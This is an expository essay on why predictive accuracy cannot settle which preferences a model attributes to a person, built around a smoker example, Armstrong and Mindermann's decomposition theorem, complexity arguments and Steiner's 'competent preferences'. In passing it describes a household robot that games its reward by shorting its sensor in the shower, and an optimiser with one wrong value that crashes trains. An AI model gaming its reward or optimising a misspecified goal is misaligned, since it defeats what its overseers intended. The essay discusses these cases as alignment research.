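# Criteria for models of human preference beyond predictive accuracy

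## What models of people are for, and what prediction measures

A model of a person is a description from which someone can work out what that person is likely to do. Parents and shopkeepers use rough mental models, while economists, psychologists and computer scientists write down exact ones. Many of these models also attribute preferences, for example by saying that a woman took the early train because she wanted a seat. Those attributions matter because welfare economists, doctors and the designers of recommendation software all try to give people what they want. But nobody can observe a want, only behaviour, including speech.

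Two models can make the same predictions about everything a person will do and still attribute different preferences to her. Predictive accuracy cannot decide between them, so anyone who takes the preferences seriously needs another criterion. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several, including that the preferences be consistent, that they portray her as mostly sensible, that they correspond to something in her head, and that she recognise them herself.

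Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and remark that a model might predict her behavior well and still miss what she values. As a test case, suppose that she lights a cigarette after her morning coffee and at a few other fixed times each day, and that whenever her sister brings up smoking, she says she wishes she could quit.

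### Policies, reward functions and planners

The smoker's policy describes what she would do in every situation considered. Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their users want, pictures the complete version as a lookup table that lists every sequence of observations she might make and what she would do next. Talking counts as doing, so the table includes her answer to her sister as well as her cigarette with coffee.

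There are no wants in a lookup table. To bring them in, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, account for the policy with two parts. The first is a reward function, R, which economists call a utility function. For each situation and each action open to her there, it gives a number between −1 and 1 that stands for how much she is supposed to want that action. The second part is a planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. Whatever intelligence she has sits in the planner, and so do her forgetfulness, her false beliefs and her bad habits. A planner and a reward function together form a decomposition of the policy π when

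p(R) = π,

that is, when this planner, given these wants, produces exactly the behaviour in the table.

A model is agent-shaped if it describes a person as having wants and acting on them, well or badly. An inferred preference is one that such a model attributes to the person based on her behaviour.

The simplest planner always takes the action with the highest reward, but a planner need not be rational. Evans and colleagues built theirs around hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to explain temptation and procrastination. In its simplest form, a reward that is d days away is worth only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. If someone who discounts this way is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the $110 is worth only $55 to her now, so she takes the $100. If both offers are moved thirty days into the future, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about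 $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. But when the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100. Her liking for money hasn't changed, so the reversal comes entirely from the planner. A planner like this could also produce a smoker who resolves every evening to quit but smokes again the next morning.

### How to score a prediction

Predictive accuracy is how much probability a model assigns to behaviour that was not used to fit it. A model tested on the same data it was fitted to could score perfectly by memorising that data.

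The usual measure of predictive accuracy is the log score. Before the person acts, the model assigns a probability to each possible action. Its loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the action she took. A model that gave an 80% probability to her lighting the coffee cigarette loses 0.32 bits if she lights it and 2.32 bits if she doesn't. A model that assigns 50% to each of two actions always loses 1 bit. A model that assigns 100% to one action loses nothing if she takes it and an infinite amount if she doesn't.

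This formula is strictly proper, a property that many others lack and that *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Good. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by forecasting the true distribution. If somebody smokes after lunch on 70% of days, at random, a forecast of 70% loses 0.88 bits a day on average. Exaggerating to 90% raises the loss to 1.10, and hedging to 50% raises it to 1. No forecast can have an expected loss below 0.88 for this person. Perfect prediction means giving each action its true probability, and it brings the loss to zero only if her behaviour has no randomness in it.

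Psychologists now run this test on a very large scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by further training a large language model on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, where its average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for a collection of specialised cognitive models. These losses use natural logarithms, as is conventional in this line of work. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, gives the loss from guessing at random among k options as ln(k), which is 0.69 for two. In bits, Centaur's loss was about 0.63 per choice and the specialised models' was about 0.81.

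The specialised models included prospect theory, in which people making risky choices value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and several models of how people learn from reward. These models include numbers for how much an outcome is worth to someone. Centaur has no separate component for what people want, and it predicted better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments.

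A newer model makes the same point with far less machinery. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE from layers of associative memory that store prediction errors and gradually forget them. It has fewer than half a million parameters and, again, no wants. On 597,873 choices from sessions outside its training data it lost about 0.63 bits per choice, while Centaur lost about 0.94. (CORE had trained on other sessions from the same experiments, which presumably helped. Centaur's two scores also show how much a loss depends on which choices go into the test.)

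Both results are averages over thousands of people, but a preference belongs to an individual. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) gave 591 people several decision tasks each and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another. The model was then tested on new people, predicting their choices between uncertain payoffs using only their behaviour in a quite different kind of task. Its loss was 0.79 in natural logarithms, against 0.83 for Centaur. The gain is small, but it disappears if the model is given somebody else's record, so something about the individual carries over from task to task. That could be what the person wants, but it could equally be a habit or how much attention they pay to experiments.

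### The best predictor of all

The most accurate possible model of a person would contain no psychology. A list of the position and motion of every atom in the smoker's body and surroundings, together with the laws of physics, would predict her behavior better than any theory of addiction, but the list would not include her cravings or her wish to quit.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls prediction from physical make-up the physical stance, and its atom-by-atom version "the grand and impractical strategy of Laplace". Nobody can infer the state of a person's atoms from her behaviour, or hold that much information in mind. People instead take the intentional stance towards one another: they treat the other person as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her position, and expect her to act accordingly. A friend who knows that a smoker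 has run out of cigarettes and that the shop shuts at nine can predict where she will be at ten to nine. The method takes little effort and works surprisingly often.

Dennett argued that wants are more than a substitute for physics we can't do. In a passage reproduced on a Lancaster University course page, *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict every movement of every human body without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. In his view, they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only to someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires. He may well be right, but the atom-by-atom description is still more accurate, so anyone who cares about those patterns is already judging models by something besides their predictions. Even if such patterns exist, we still don't know whether the smoker's pattern is that of a woman who wants to smoke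 or of one who wants to stop.

### Four uses for a model

Whether a model without wants is any good depends on the job, and people want models of people for at least four.

Prediction is the most obvious use for a model of people. An advertiser wants to know who will click, and a clinic wants to know who will finish a course of antibiotics. The log score measures roughly the right thing for these purposes, though a model that is excellent at predicting who will finish their antibiotics may be very bad at predicting who will laugh at a joke.

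Sometimes a model of people is meant to help choose good actions. An economist may work out how a well-informed saver would spread her money over a lifetime. Hardly any real saver behaves like that, but this is not a flaw in the model, because its purpose is to recommend. Christiano considered software that infers what its user wants and then helps her get it, ideally by making better decisions than she would. He observed that a perfectly accurate model of her leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To improve on her decisions, the software needs to know which of them are mistakes, and choosing the more accurate model does not reveal that. Christiano posed what he ironically called the easy problem, which is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants, given a complete lookup table of her behavior and unlimited computing power. He considered it wide open.

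Other models have to fit the way people already talk. If the law forbids a bank to weigh an applicant's religion, the bank may need a model that represents religion separately, so that the bank can exclude it from the decision. Similarly, people can use a model to answer "What does she want?" only if some part of the model plays the role that the word "want" plays in conversation.

Finally, psychologists and neuroscientists use models to understand how the mind works. An unfinished model can help them if it leads them to the right way of thinking about the brain, while an excellent predictor can fail to help. Binz and Schulz themselves call a good fit to choices "necessary but not sufficient", and they then tested whether CORE, when making its own choices, would reproduce effects already known from human experiments. It reproduced 50 of 67.

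Centaur has been criticised more on this point. Binz and colleagues reported that its uncertainty about a choice tracks how long people take to make it, and they counted this as predicting something beyond choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts that Centaur closely matches behaviour but gives the reaction-time result little weight. People are slower when a choice is more uncertain, so any model with the right choice probabilities will track their reaction times, whatever goes on inside it. That objection seems correct, and it would apply to any predictor trained in the same way.

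Inferring preferences belongs mostly with choosing good actions and with fitting ordinary talk, while the log score was designed for prediction. (Whether the demands of a job can justify a standard for judging models is a harder matter.)

### Four models of one smoker

Here are four models of the woman with the coffee. Each assigns a reward to lighting a cigarette and a reward to telling her sister that she wants to quit. Every alternative to these two actions has a reward of 0.

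| Model | Lighting up | Telling her sister | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0 | 0 | Returns her actual policy, whatever the rewards |
| Contented-smoker | 1 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Lapsing-quitter | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward, except that a cue such as coffee makes her smoke |
| Inverted | −1 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |

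The black-box model is the lookup table again. It attributes no wants to her, and the zeros only fill the columns. In the contented-smoker model, she wants to smoke and does what she wants. She talks of quitting because she also likes to keep the peace with her sister. In the lapsing-quitter model, she means what she says about quitting, but the cues lead her to smoke anyway. In the inverted model, she always does what she likes least, so she hates cigarettes, telling her sister that she wishes to quit, and presumably the coffee.

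All four models predict that she will light up after coffee and that she will tell her sister she wishes she could stop, and each loses 0 bits on every occasion. But someone who wanted to treat her well would act very differently depending on which model they believed. A carton of cigarettes would be a fine birthday present under the contented-smoker model but a cruel one under the lapsing-quitter model, where a kind friend would suggest tea instead of coffee. The black-box model provides no guidance on how to treat her.

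Learning more about the smoker can't distinguish between models that match her whole policy, because a policy covers every situation considered. Suppose she is offered a place at a clinic for people who want to stop, and she accepts. A crude contented-smoker model would have got that wrong, but a careful one gives her a taste for being seen to try, and then predicts her response as well as the lapsing-quitter model does. Asking her outright doesn't help either, because her answers are also part of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that rival decompositions exist for any policy, not just a smoker's.

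Nearly everyone will reject the inverted model immediately, and most people who have known a smoker will lean towards the lapsing quitter. They are probably right about both, but they can't have reached these judgments by comparing predictions. They are relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which selects among decompositions with identical predictions and so cannot come from observation alone. What could justify such an assumption, and therefore a preference for one of these four models over the other three?

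## Why perfect prediction leaves preferences undetermined

An observer who knows the smoker's whole policy and everything about the world she acts in can predict her behavior perfectly and has nothing more to learn from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer this much knowledge to set aside the ordinary problem of having too little data. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with her policy π when the two form a decomposition of it, p(R) = π. The observer still has to choose one compatible pair. If his observations were enough to make that choice, he could learn what she wants from the reward function without a normative assumption.

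### Any wants fit any behaviour

Even a perfect predictor of a person's behaviour cannot infer her reward function from that behaviour alone. Let π be her policy, and pick any reward function R, even one that rewards only feeding pigeons. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour. This proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, works for every R and every π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

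Preferences remain undetermined even if we ban planners that ignore their input. Suppose the smoker is only ever in two situations, having coffee or hearing her sister bring up smoking, and has only two actions, lighting up or saying that she wants to quit. She then has four possible policies. If every reward must be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions, and a planner is any rule that assigns one of the four policies to each of them. Whether a reward function has her loving cigarettes or loathing them, exactly a quarter of all planners turn it into her actual policy. So if an observer starts by treating all planners as equally likely, whatever she wants, observing her policy won't change his beliefs about what she wants. Banning the planners that ignore their input rules out the same number of matching planners for each reward function, so it doesn't help him.

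Only an opinion about planners could move him. In the notation of probability, the chance of seeing policy π if she has reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the observer's prior opinion of how people turn wants into actions, the left-hand side has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise.

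Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of someone's rewards changes neither her behaviour nor the order of her preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also predict the same behaviour in one environment but not in another, in which case watching her somewhere new can help. Even when the planner is known, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", a term that is attached to situations and cancels out of every choice. The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse than these because the observer has already seen what she does everywhere, and the reward functions that still fit include direct opposites.

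### Three degenerate pairs

Most of the planners in that count are gibberish. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, that anyone who has the policy can build immediately. These pairs are exact versions of the black-box, contented-smoker and inverted models.

In the table, the smoker's actual policy is to light up after coffee and talk about quitting when her sister brings it up. The numbers are the rewards each model attributes to her.

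| Model | Coffee: light up | Coffee: talk of quitting | Sister: light up | Sister: talk of quitting | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent: returns her policy regardless |
| Contented-smoker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Greedy: takes the highest reward |
| Inverted | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward |
| Lapsing-quitter | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Greedy, except that coffee makes her smoke |
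| Lapsing-quitter, flipped | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Anti-greedy, except that coffee makes her smoke |

The black-box model pairs the planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. The contented-smoker model assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its greedy planner picks the action with the larger reward. Smoking after coffee and talking to her sister about quitting therefore have the same explanation, since each has a reward of 1 in the situation where she does it. The inverted model negates those rewards and has her pick the smaller number. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a blog post on the same result, describes the three models without symbols, saying that we are "always fully rational", or always fully anti-rational, or we don't prefer anything to anything.

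The lapsing-quitter model isn't degenerate. On its rewards the greedy choice after coffee would be to talk of quitting, so its planner needs a special clause about coffee. It still has an opposite that fits equally well, as every compatible pair does. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

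and the flipped pair produces the same behaviour as the original. The flipped lapsing quitter is an odd woman. She loves to smoke and hates telling her sister that she wants to stop, and as a rule she does whatever she likes least. Coffee is the one thing that gets her to do what she enjoys.

### What a wrong guess can cost

A friend who wants to treat the smoker well has to act on some guess about her wants. His regret is the amount by which his plan falls short of the best plan for what she really wants. If her reward function could be anything, then whatever plan he chooses,

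worst-case regret of his plan ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The proof takes the reward function R with the largest gap between the value of the best plan, M, and that of the worst, m. If the friend's plan is worth v under R, it falls short of the best by M − v. But her true reward function might be −R, in which case the best plan is worth −m and his is worth −v, a shortfall of v − m. The two shortfalls add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

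Suppose the friend is deciding whether to give her a carton of cigarettes. If she is a contented smoker, the carton is worth 1 to her and its absence −1. If she is trying to quit, these values are reversed. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, so his regret is 2. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is 1 in both cases. If he gives her the carton with probability q, his expected regret is 2(1 − q) if she is a contented smoker and 2q if she is trying to quit, and the larger of these is never less than 1. So randomizing can halve his worst-case expected regret but can't reduce it further.

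Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction. That is true for someone who commits to a guess, but the inequality guarantees only half the maximum, and only in the worst case. A friend with good reason to think she is trying to quit can expect to do much better, though his reason will rest on some assumption about planners.

Everitt and colleagues describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot could decide that this reading is false and bake cakes instead, but if every kind of fault is possible, it can't tell whether the shower reading or the cake reading is the false one. A planner distorts wants as they become behaviour, much as the fault distorts the rewards the robot observes, so a reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference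 submission objected that the no-free-lunch theorem wasn't new. The objection seems right, and the published paper credits the bound to its source. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) added a proportional version, in which every policy risks losing at least half of the attainable value if the set of reward functions that might be true is rich enough.

Being nearly right may not be much protection either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model software that optimises the world for an imperfect copy of human values. In their example, the software controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The software has the first three values exactly right but assigns the collision a value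 of 1, so it crashes the trains. They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a mistake about a single outcome can be enough for a sufficiently powerful optimiser to bring about the worst one, however many outcomes there are. Choosing a birthday present involves less optimisation, so the friend only needs to be roughly right.

### Does the shortest explanation win?

Choosing the simplest explanation usually resolves the ambiguity that theorems of this kind establish. Infinitely many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but nearly everyone expects 10 next because "add two" is much shorter than the alternatives. Perhaps the observer should likewise pick the simplest compatible pair.

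Armstrong and Mindermann make this exact by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for a compatible planner and reward function into a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

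The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that floor. A program for the policy becomes the black-box model if we add a short wrapper that returns the policy whatever the rewards are. It becomes the contented-smoker model if we instead add a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other, plus a loop that picks the action with the largest reward. The inverted model needs the same lines and two minus signs. As an invented example, suppose that the shortest program for the smoker's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and that each of these additions is 100 bits long. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 999,900 bits, and none of the degenerate pairs is longer than 1,000,100.

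The sensible pair is the one that people who knew her would endorse. Its flipped version is only two minus signs longer, so the shortest-program test can't clearly separate what she wants from its exact opposite.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal blog post, gives much the same proof in a few lines. It also describes how complexity can move between planner and reward without increasing the total. The black-box model puts all the complexity in the planner, and the contented-smoker model puts it all in the rewards.

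That picture also explains why the obvious repairs fail. Requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one, and requiring simple rewards favours rewards that are all zero. A hybrid can satisfy the requirement that planner and rewards be about equally complex. For example, the smoker might want nothing from Monday to Thursday, when she acts like a machine, and want to do whatever she does from Friday to Sunday.

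Another repair is to count running time as well as length. This may penalise the contented-smoker model, because its planner must consult the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner which can read the program for the rewards could recognise the wrapper and run the policy just once. On one of their two measures, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, this shortcut is hardly needed, because consulting the policy twice instead of once adds only one bit.

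### What the proofs leave to conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but the sensible pair could be close to it too, or could even be the shortest. The conclusion that a search for the shortest explanation would pass over the sensible pair also requires that pair to be substantially longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture and argue for it informally.

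Their main argument concerns mistakes. A sensible pair contains a record of where the person goes wrong and by how much. In the table, the contented smoker never loses anything by her choices, the woman of the inverted model loses 1 every time, and with all rewards at zero there is nothing to lose. Only the lapsing quitter and her flipped version have uneven records. The lapsing quitter loses 1 after coffee and nothing with her sister, and the flipped version does the reverse. Recording that takes about one bit in a toy world. A real person's record would have to cover her whole life, including biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to contain the size of that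 effect for each product and for this particular person.

They also argue that the wants we infer from behaviour depend on who interprets it. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair seems to include information about the judge that the smoker's policy does not contain. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

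These arguments make it very plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but the smoker's policy is complex too. The conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest program for that policy, and this claim has less support than it seems to. A brain produced her behaviour, so perhaps the shortest program for that behaviour represents something she wants and a weakness that gets in the way. If so, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to write down her policy, and the degenerate pairs, which must contain some program for that policy, would be slightly longer. The proofs don't rule this out. The best reply is that a sensible pair specifies both her behaviour and which parts of it are mistakes. Describing both must take more bits than describing the behaviour alone, unless some short rule derives the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, but that is only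 moderate evidence that none exists.

The reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission had similar doubts. One called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, though the authors' reply persuaded that reviewer to raise the score. Another complained that the paper made strong claims without experimental support, and pointed out that no human performs any task in it. The lack of human evidence matters mainly for the conjecture, which is about real people, because the theorems hold for any policy.

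Another complaint was that "nearly as short" depends on an unspecified constant. The published version still gives no number, and calls a programming language reasonable if wrapping and flipping add at most c bits, for a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough". The size of c matters because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability. If two minus signs add ten bits, the flipped account of the lapsing quitter is 1,024 times less probable than the original, which seems to favour the common-sense account decisively.

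The ten bits depend on the choice of language. If the language's basic instruction were "avoid" instead of "seek", the flipped pair could be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could even design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0". By the invariance theorem, a standard result, changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes, as textbooks do, that complexity doesn't essentially depend on the language. This is reasonable when the theories compared make different predictions. A bad theory of the tides needs another correction every year, so its length eventually exceeds a good theory's by more than any constant. The smoker's sensible pair and its flipped version never make mistakes that need correcting, so the choice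 of language determines which is shorter, and no amount of data can change that.

This also helps with the worry that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and a starting state. An empty starting state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens would be only a little longer than the shortest such pair, yet few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple theories. But physicists want laws mostly to work out what would happen in cases they haven't observed, while the smoker's policy already covers every case. Also, nobody has to act differently depending on whether a law of physics contains a redundant pair of minus signs.

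### The physical person

The argument so far has compared descriptions of a policy. A commenter called Veedrac objected that the smoker is also a physical system, and that a minus sign that adds little to a description might be hard to build. Veedrac used a mountain as an analogy. A program for descending a height map is about as short as one for climbing the inverted map, but a physical system that goes down the mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs the mountain's inverse. Similarly, a person who competently pursues something good might be a simpler physical system than one who pursues something bad and fails with perfect consistency.

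Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argues that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation somebody adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He thinks it feels like a fact because of what he calls our empathy machine, the evolved ability to understand other people by treating them as creatures like ourselves. This ability makes the sensible reading of a smoker the easiest one to reach, and that reading predicts her well. For a mind without this ability, the same reading would be long and strange. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler account of lightning than electromagnetism does, but only to someone whose brain already models anger. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational, without being wrong.

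Armstrong is clearly right that the simplicity of the woman's body can't favour either the sensible reading or its flipped version, since both describe the same woman with the same brain. But Armstrong also asserts that preferences are only an interpretation, which Veedrac could deny. If wanting and dreading have different physical signatures, a description that calls her cravings dread is wrong about her brain, even if it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

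Armstrong and Mindermann allow, in an appendix, that looking inside an agent might help. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds them. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Now suppose an observer can read her program. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Alice surely wants the money in the first version and wants to seduce Bob in the second. But the observer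 has relied on the names of the variables, which a brain doesn't have, and his conclusion could be wrong if a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stood for something else.

Even complete knowledge of a mechanism can leave its preferences undetermined if nothing in it looks like a want. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button repeatedly, changing to a second button, or back again, whenever an outsider presses a switch. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is something like coercive brain surgery, or it might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. The switch might also change which button it enjoys. One commenter asked why we shouldn't simply say that the concept of wanting doesn't apply to this agent, any more than it does to a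 retractable pen. That seems right for this agent, but the author replied that many human values we haven't examined much behave in the same way, swayed by influences that may or may not have anything to do with what we value.

### What an assumption buys

Researchers now mostly treat the result as settled and ask which assumptions to make. Cross and colleagues cite it for the unqualified claim that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds that a bias towards simplicity isn't enough in general. The proofs support this second claim for a pair and its flipped version, but for the degenerate pairs the claim depends on the conjecture.

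One can assume a planner outright. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. In one version, they assume only that her average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In another, they assume that she settles into Boltzmann behaviour, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For each assumption, they prove either that some method of inferring her rewards has guarantees or that none can. The choice of assumption matters because it affects what can be inferred from her behaviour. If she always takes the better of two actions, her choices reveal which she prefers but not how strongly. If she is a Boltzmann chooser and takes one of them 73% of the time, that action is worth about 1 unit more to her, since e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73.

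According to earlier results summarised by Schwarzer and colleagues, inference from an incorrect planner almost always gives incorrect rewards, and in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large one in the rewards. They instead train a system on behaviour whose goal is already known, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without an explicit planner. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method depends on people behaving in use as they did in training, and on somebody having supplied the right rewards for the training examples. Supplying those rewards is easy when the task is to move a block to a target, but for smokers it would require examples from people whose real wishes about cigarettes somebody had already established.

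*normative assumptions need not be complex*, another post about the result, argues that a simple normative assumption can be enough to single out a reasonable reward function for a potentially irrational agent. Choosing between the lapsing quitter and her flipped version takes a single bit. Banning the three degenerate pairs by name takes only a few more bits, but it accomplishes little because it doesn't exclude other pairs, such as one describing a contented smoker who turns anti-rational on Tuesdays.

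## Whether a model gives preference talk a clear meaning

If we knew what is wrong with the three degenerate pairs, we could exclude other pairs with the same fault. One defect they share is that the smoker can never get what she wants on one occasion and miss it on another. Calling something her preference therefore adds nothing to a description of her behaviour. This suggests the modest criterion that if a model attributes preferences to someone, statements about those preferences should have a clear meaning.

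A model meets this criterion if some part of it plays the role of a preference, so that each of these statements could be true and could also be false:

- She wants X.
- She failed to get X.
- She was wrong about how to get X.

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on how software might learn human values, Charlie Steiner retells a story about trainers who wanted a clean pool, so they gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish, tear it up, and deliver it one scrap at a time. The trainers did not get a clean pool, and they were wrong about how to get one. A lookup table of the trainers' movements might predict every fish they threw, but no part of the table would represent what they wanted, so it could not represent their mistake about how to get it.

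### Wanting whatever one does

The simplest way to include wants in a model is to define them as whatever the person does, as the contented-smoker model does. "She wants to light up" then means only that she lights up, and "she failed to get what she wanted" is always false. In the inverted model, the second statement is always true, which is no more informative.

Dennett makes the same point about a lectern. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This accurately predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and chose its desires to fit.

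The remedy is to define what counts as getting X independently of what she does. For example, "she has cigarettes in her bag by nine o'clock" describes a state of the world, and she could fail to bring it about if the shop were shut or no longer sold tobacco. Failure only has to be possible, so even someone who never failed could have wants in this sense, just as a chess program that wins every game could have lost one. The lapsing-quitter model meets this criterion because, by its rewards, she does badly after coffee and well with her sister. Its flipped version also meets it, so we can't use the criterion to determine which version describes her wants correctly.

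Wants can also have a clear meaning without agreeing with each other. Steiner mentions wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim, which conflict at breakfast although each helps to predict what a person does. Someone could even prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Each of those preferences is still meaningful, because if she asks for tea and the waiter brings coffee, she has failed to get what she wanted. Consistency is a separate requirement with its own axioms, and the contented smoker's rewards satisfy it completely even though they mean nothing.

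### Competent preferences

Steiner treats meaningfulness as a matter of degree, and calls a preference *competent* to the extent that an agent-shaped model containing it predicts the person well for the model's size.

Suppose a man prefers two bananas to one. If he takes the second banana in the morning and in the evening, even after hearing propaganda against bananas, then one short clause in a model of him predicts much of his behaviour, and his preference is highly competent. But if his choice depends on which of two arguments he heard first, or on the wording of the question, and the supposed preference helps to explain nothing else about him, then including it hardly improves the model. The preference is then incompetent, though he may still say he prefers two bananas.

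A man can competently prefer two bananas whether or not he gets them. When a reader asked what it means to violate a competent preference, Steiner answered that it means leaving the preference unsatisfied. Steiner then raised a possible worry that a model might predict better by supposing that the man wants two bananas except when somebody gives him one. The reply was that a man who had received single bananas all his life could still competently prefer two if this helped explain his reactions, as it would if he complained and looked in the fruit bowl for another.

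Steiner compares these preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them, and it fails at high pressures, but engineers can use it without knowing any particle physics. The banana preference is also a small regularity that holds only in a limited domain. It covers a small part of one man's life, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function must assign a number to every action in every situation. Steiner thinks that people have many preferences like this and no "Theory of Everything" behind them.

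A simpler case shows what "well for its size" means. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars, "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, and a list of exceptions can cover a few stray dots. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description that uses it is shorter than the plain list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong at random, an efficient list of the errors takes about 730 bits, so using the bars still saves about 170 bits, less the few needed to describe them. In Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

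### One hundred cigarettes

Steiner suggests measuring a model's competence as the bits it saves in prediction over some period, minus the bits needed to write it down. In an invented example, somebody offers the smoker a cigarette 100 times, and she accepts or declines each time. Anyone who assigns 50% to each answer loses 100 bits in total.

An agent-shaped model has her wanting to quit but giving in to certain cues. It gives 90% to one answer each time and is right on 90 occasions. Its loss is

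90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 46.9 bits,

so it saves about 53. A black-box model, which is now a fitted formula and no longer a perfect lookup table, calculates her answer from the time of day and her last few answers, and it contains no wants. It gives 95% to one answer each time and is right on 95 occasions.

| Model | Loss | Saving over coin-flipping | Charge for complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
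| Agent-shaped | 46.9 | 53.1 | 20 | 33.1 |
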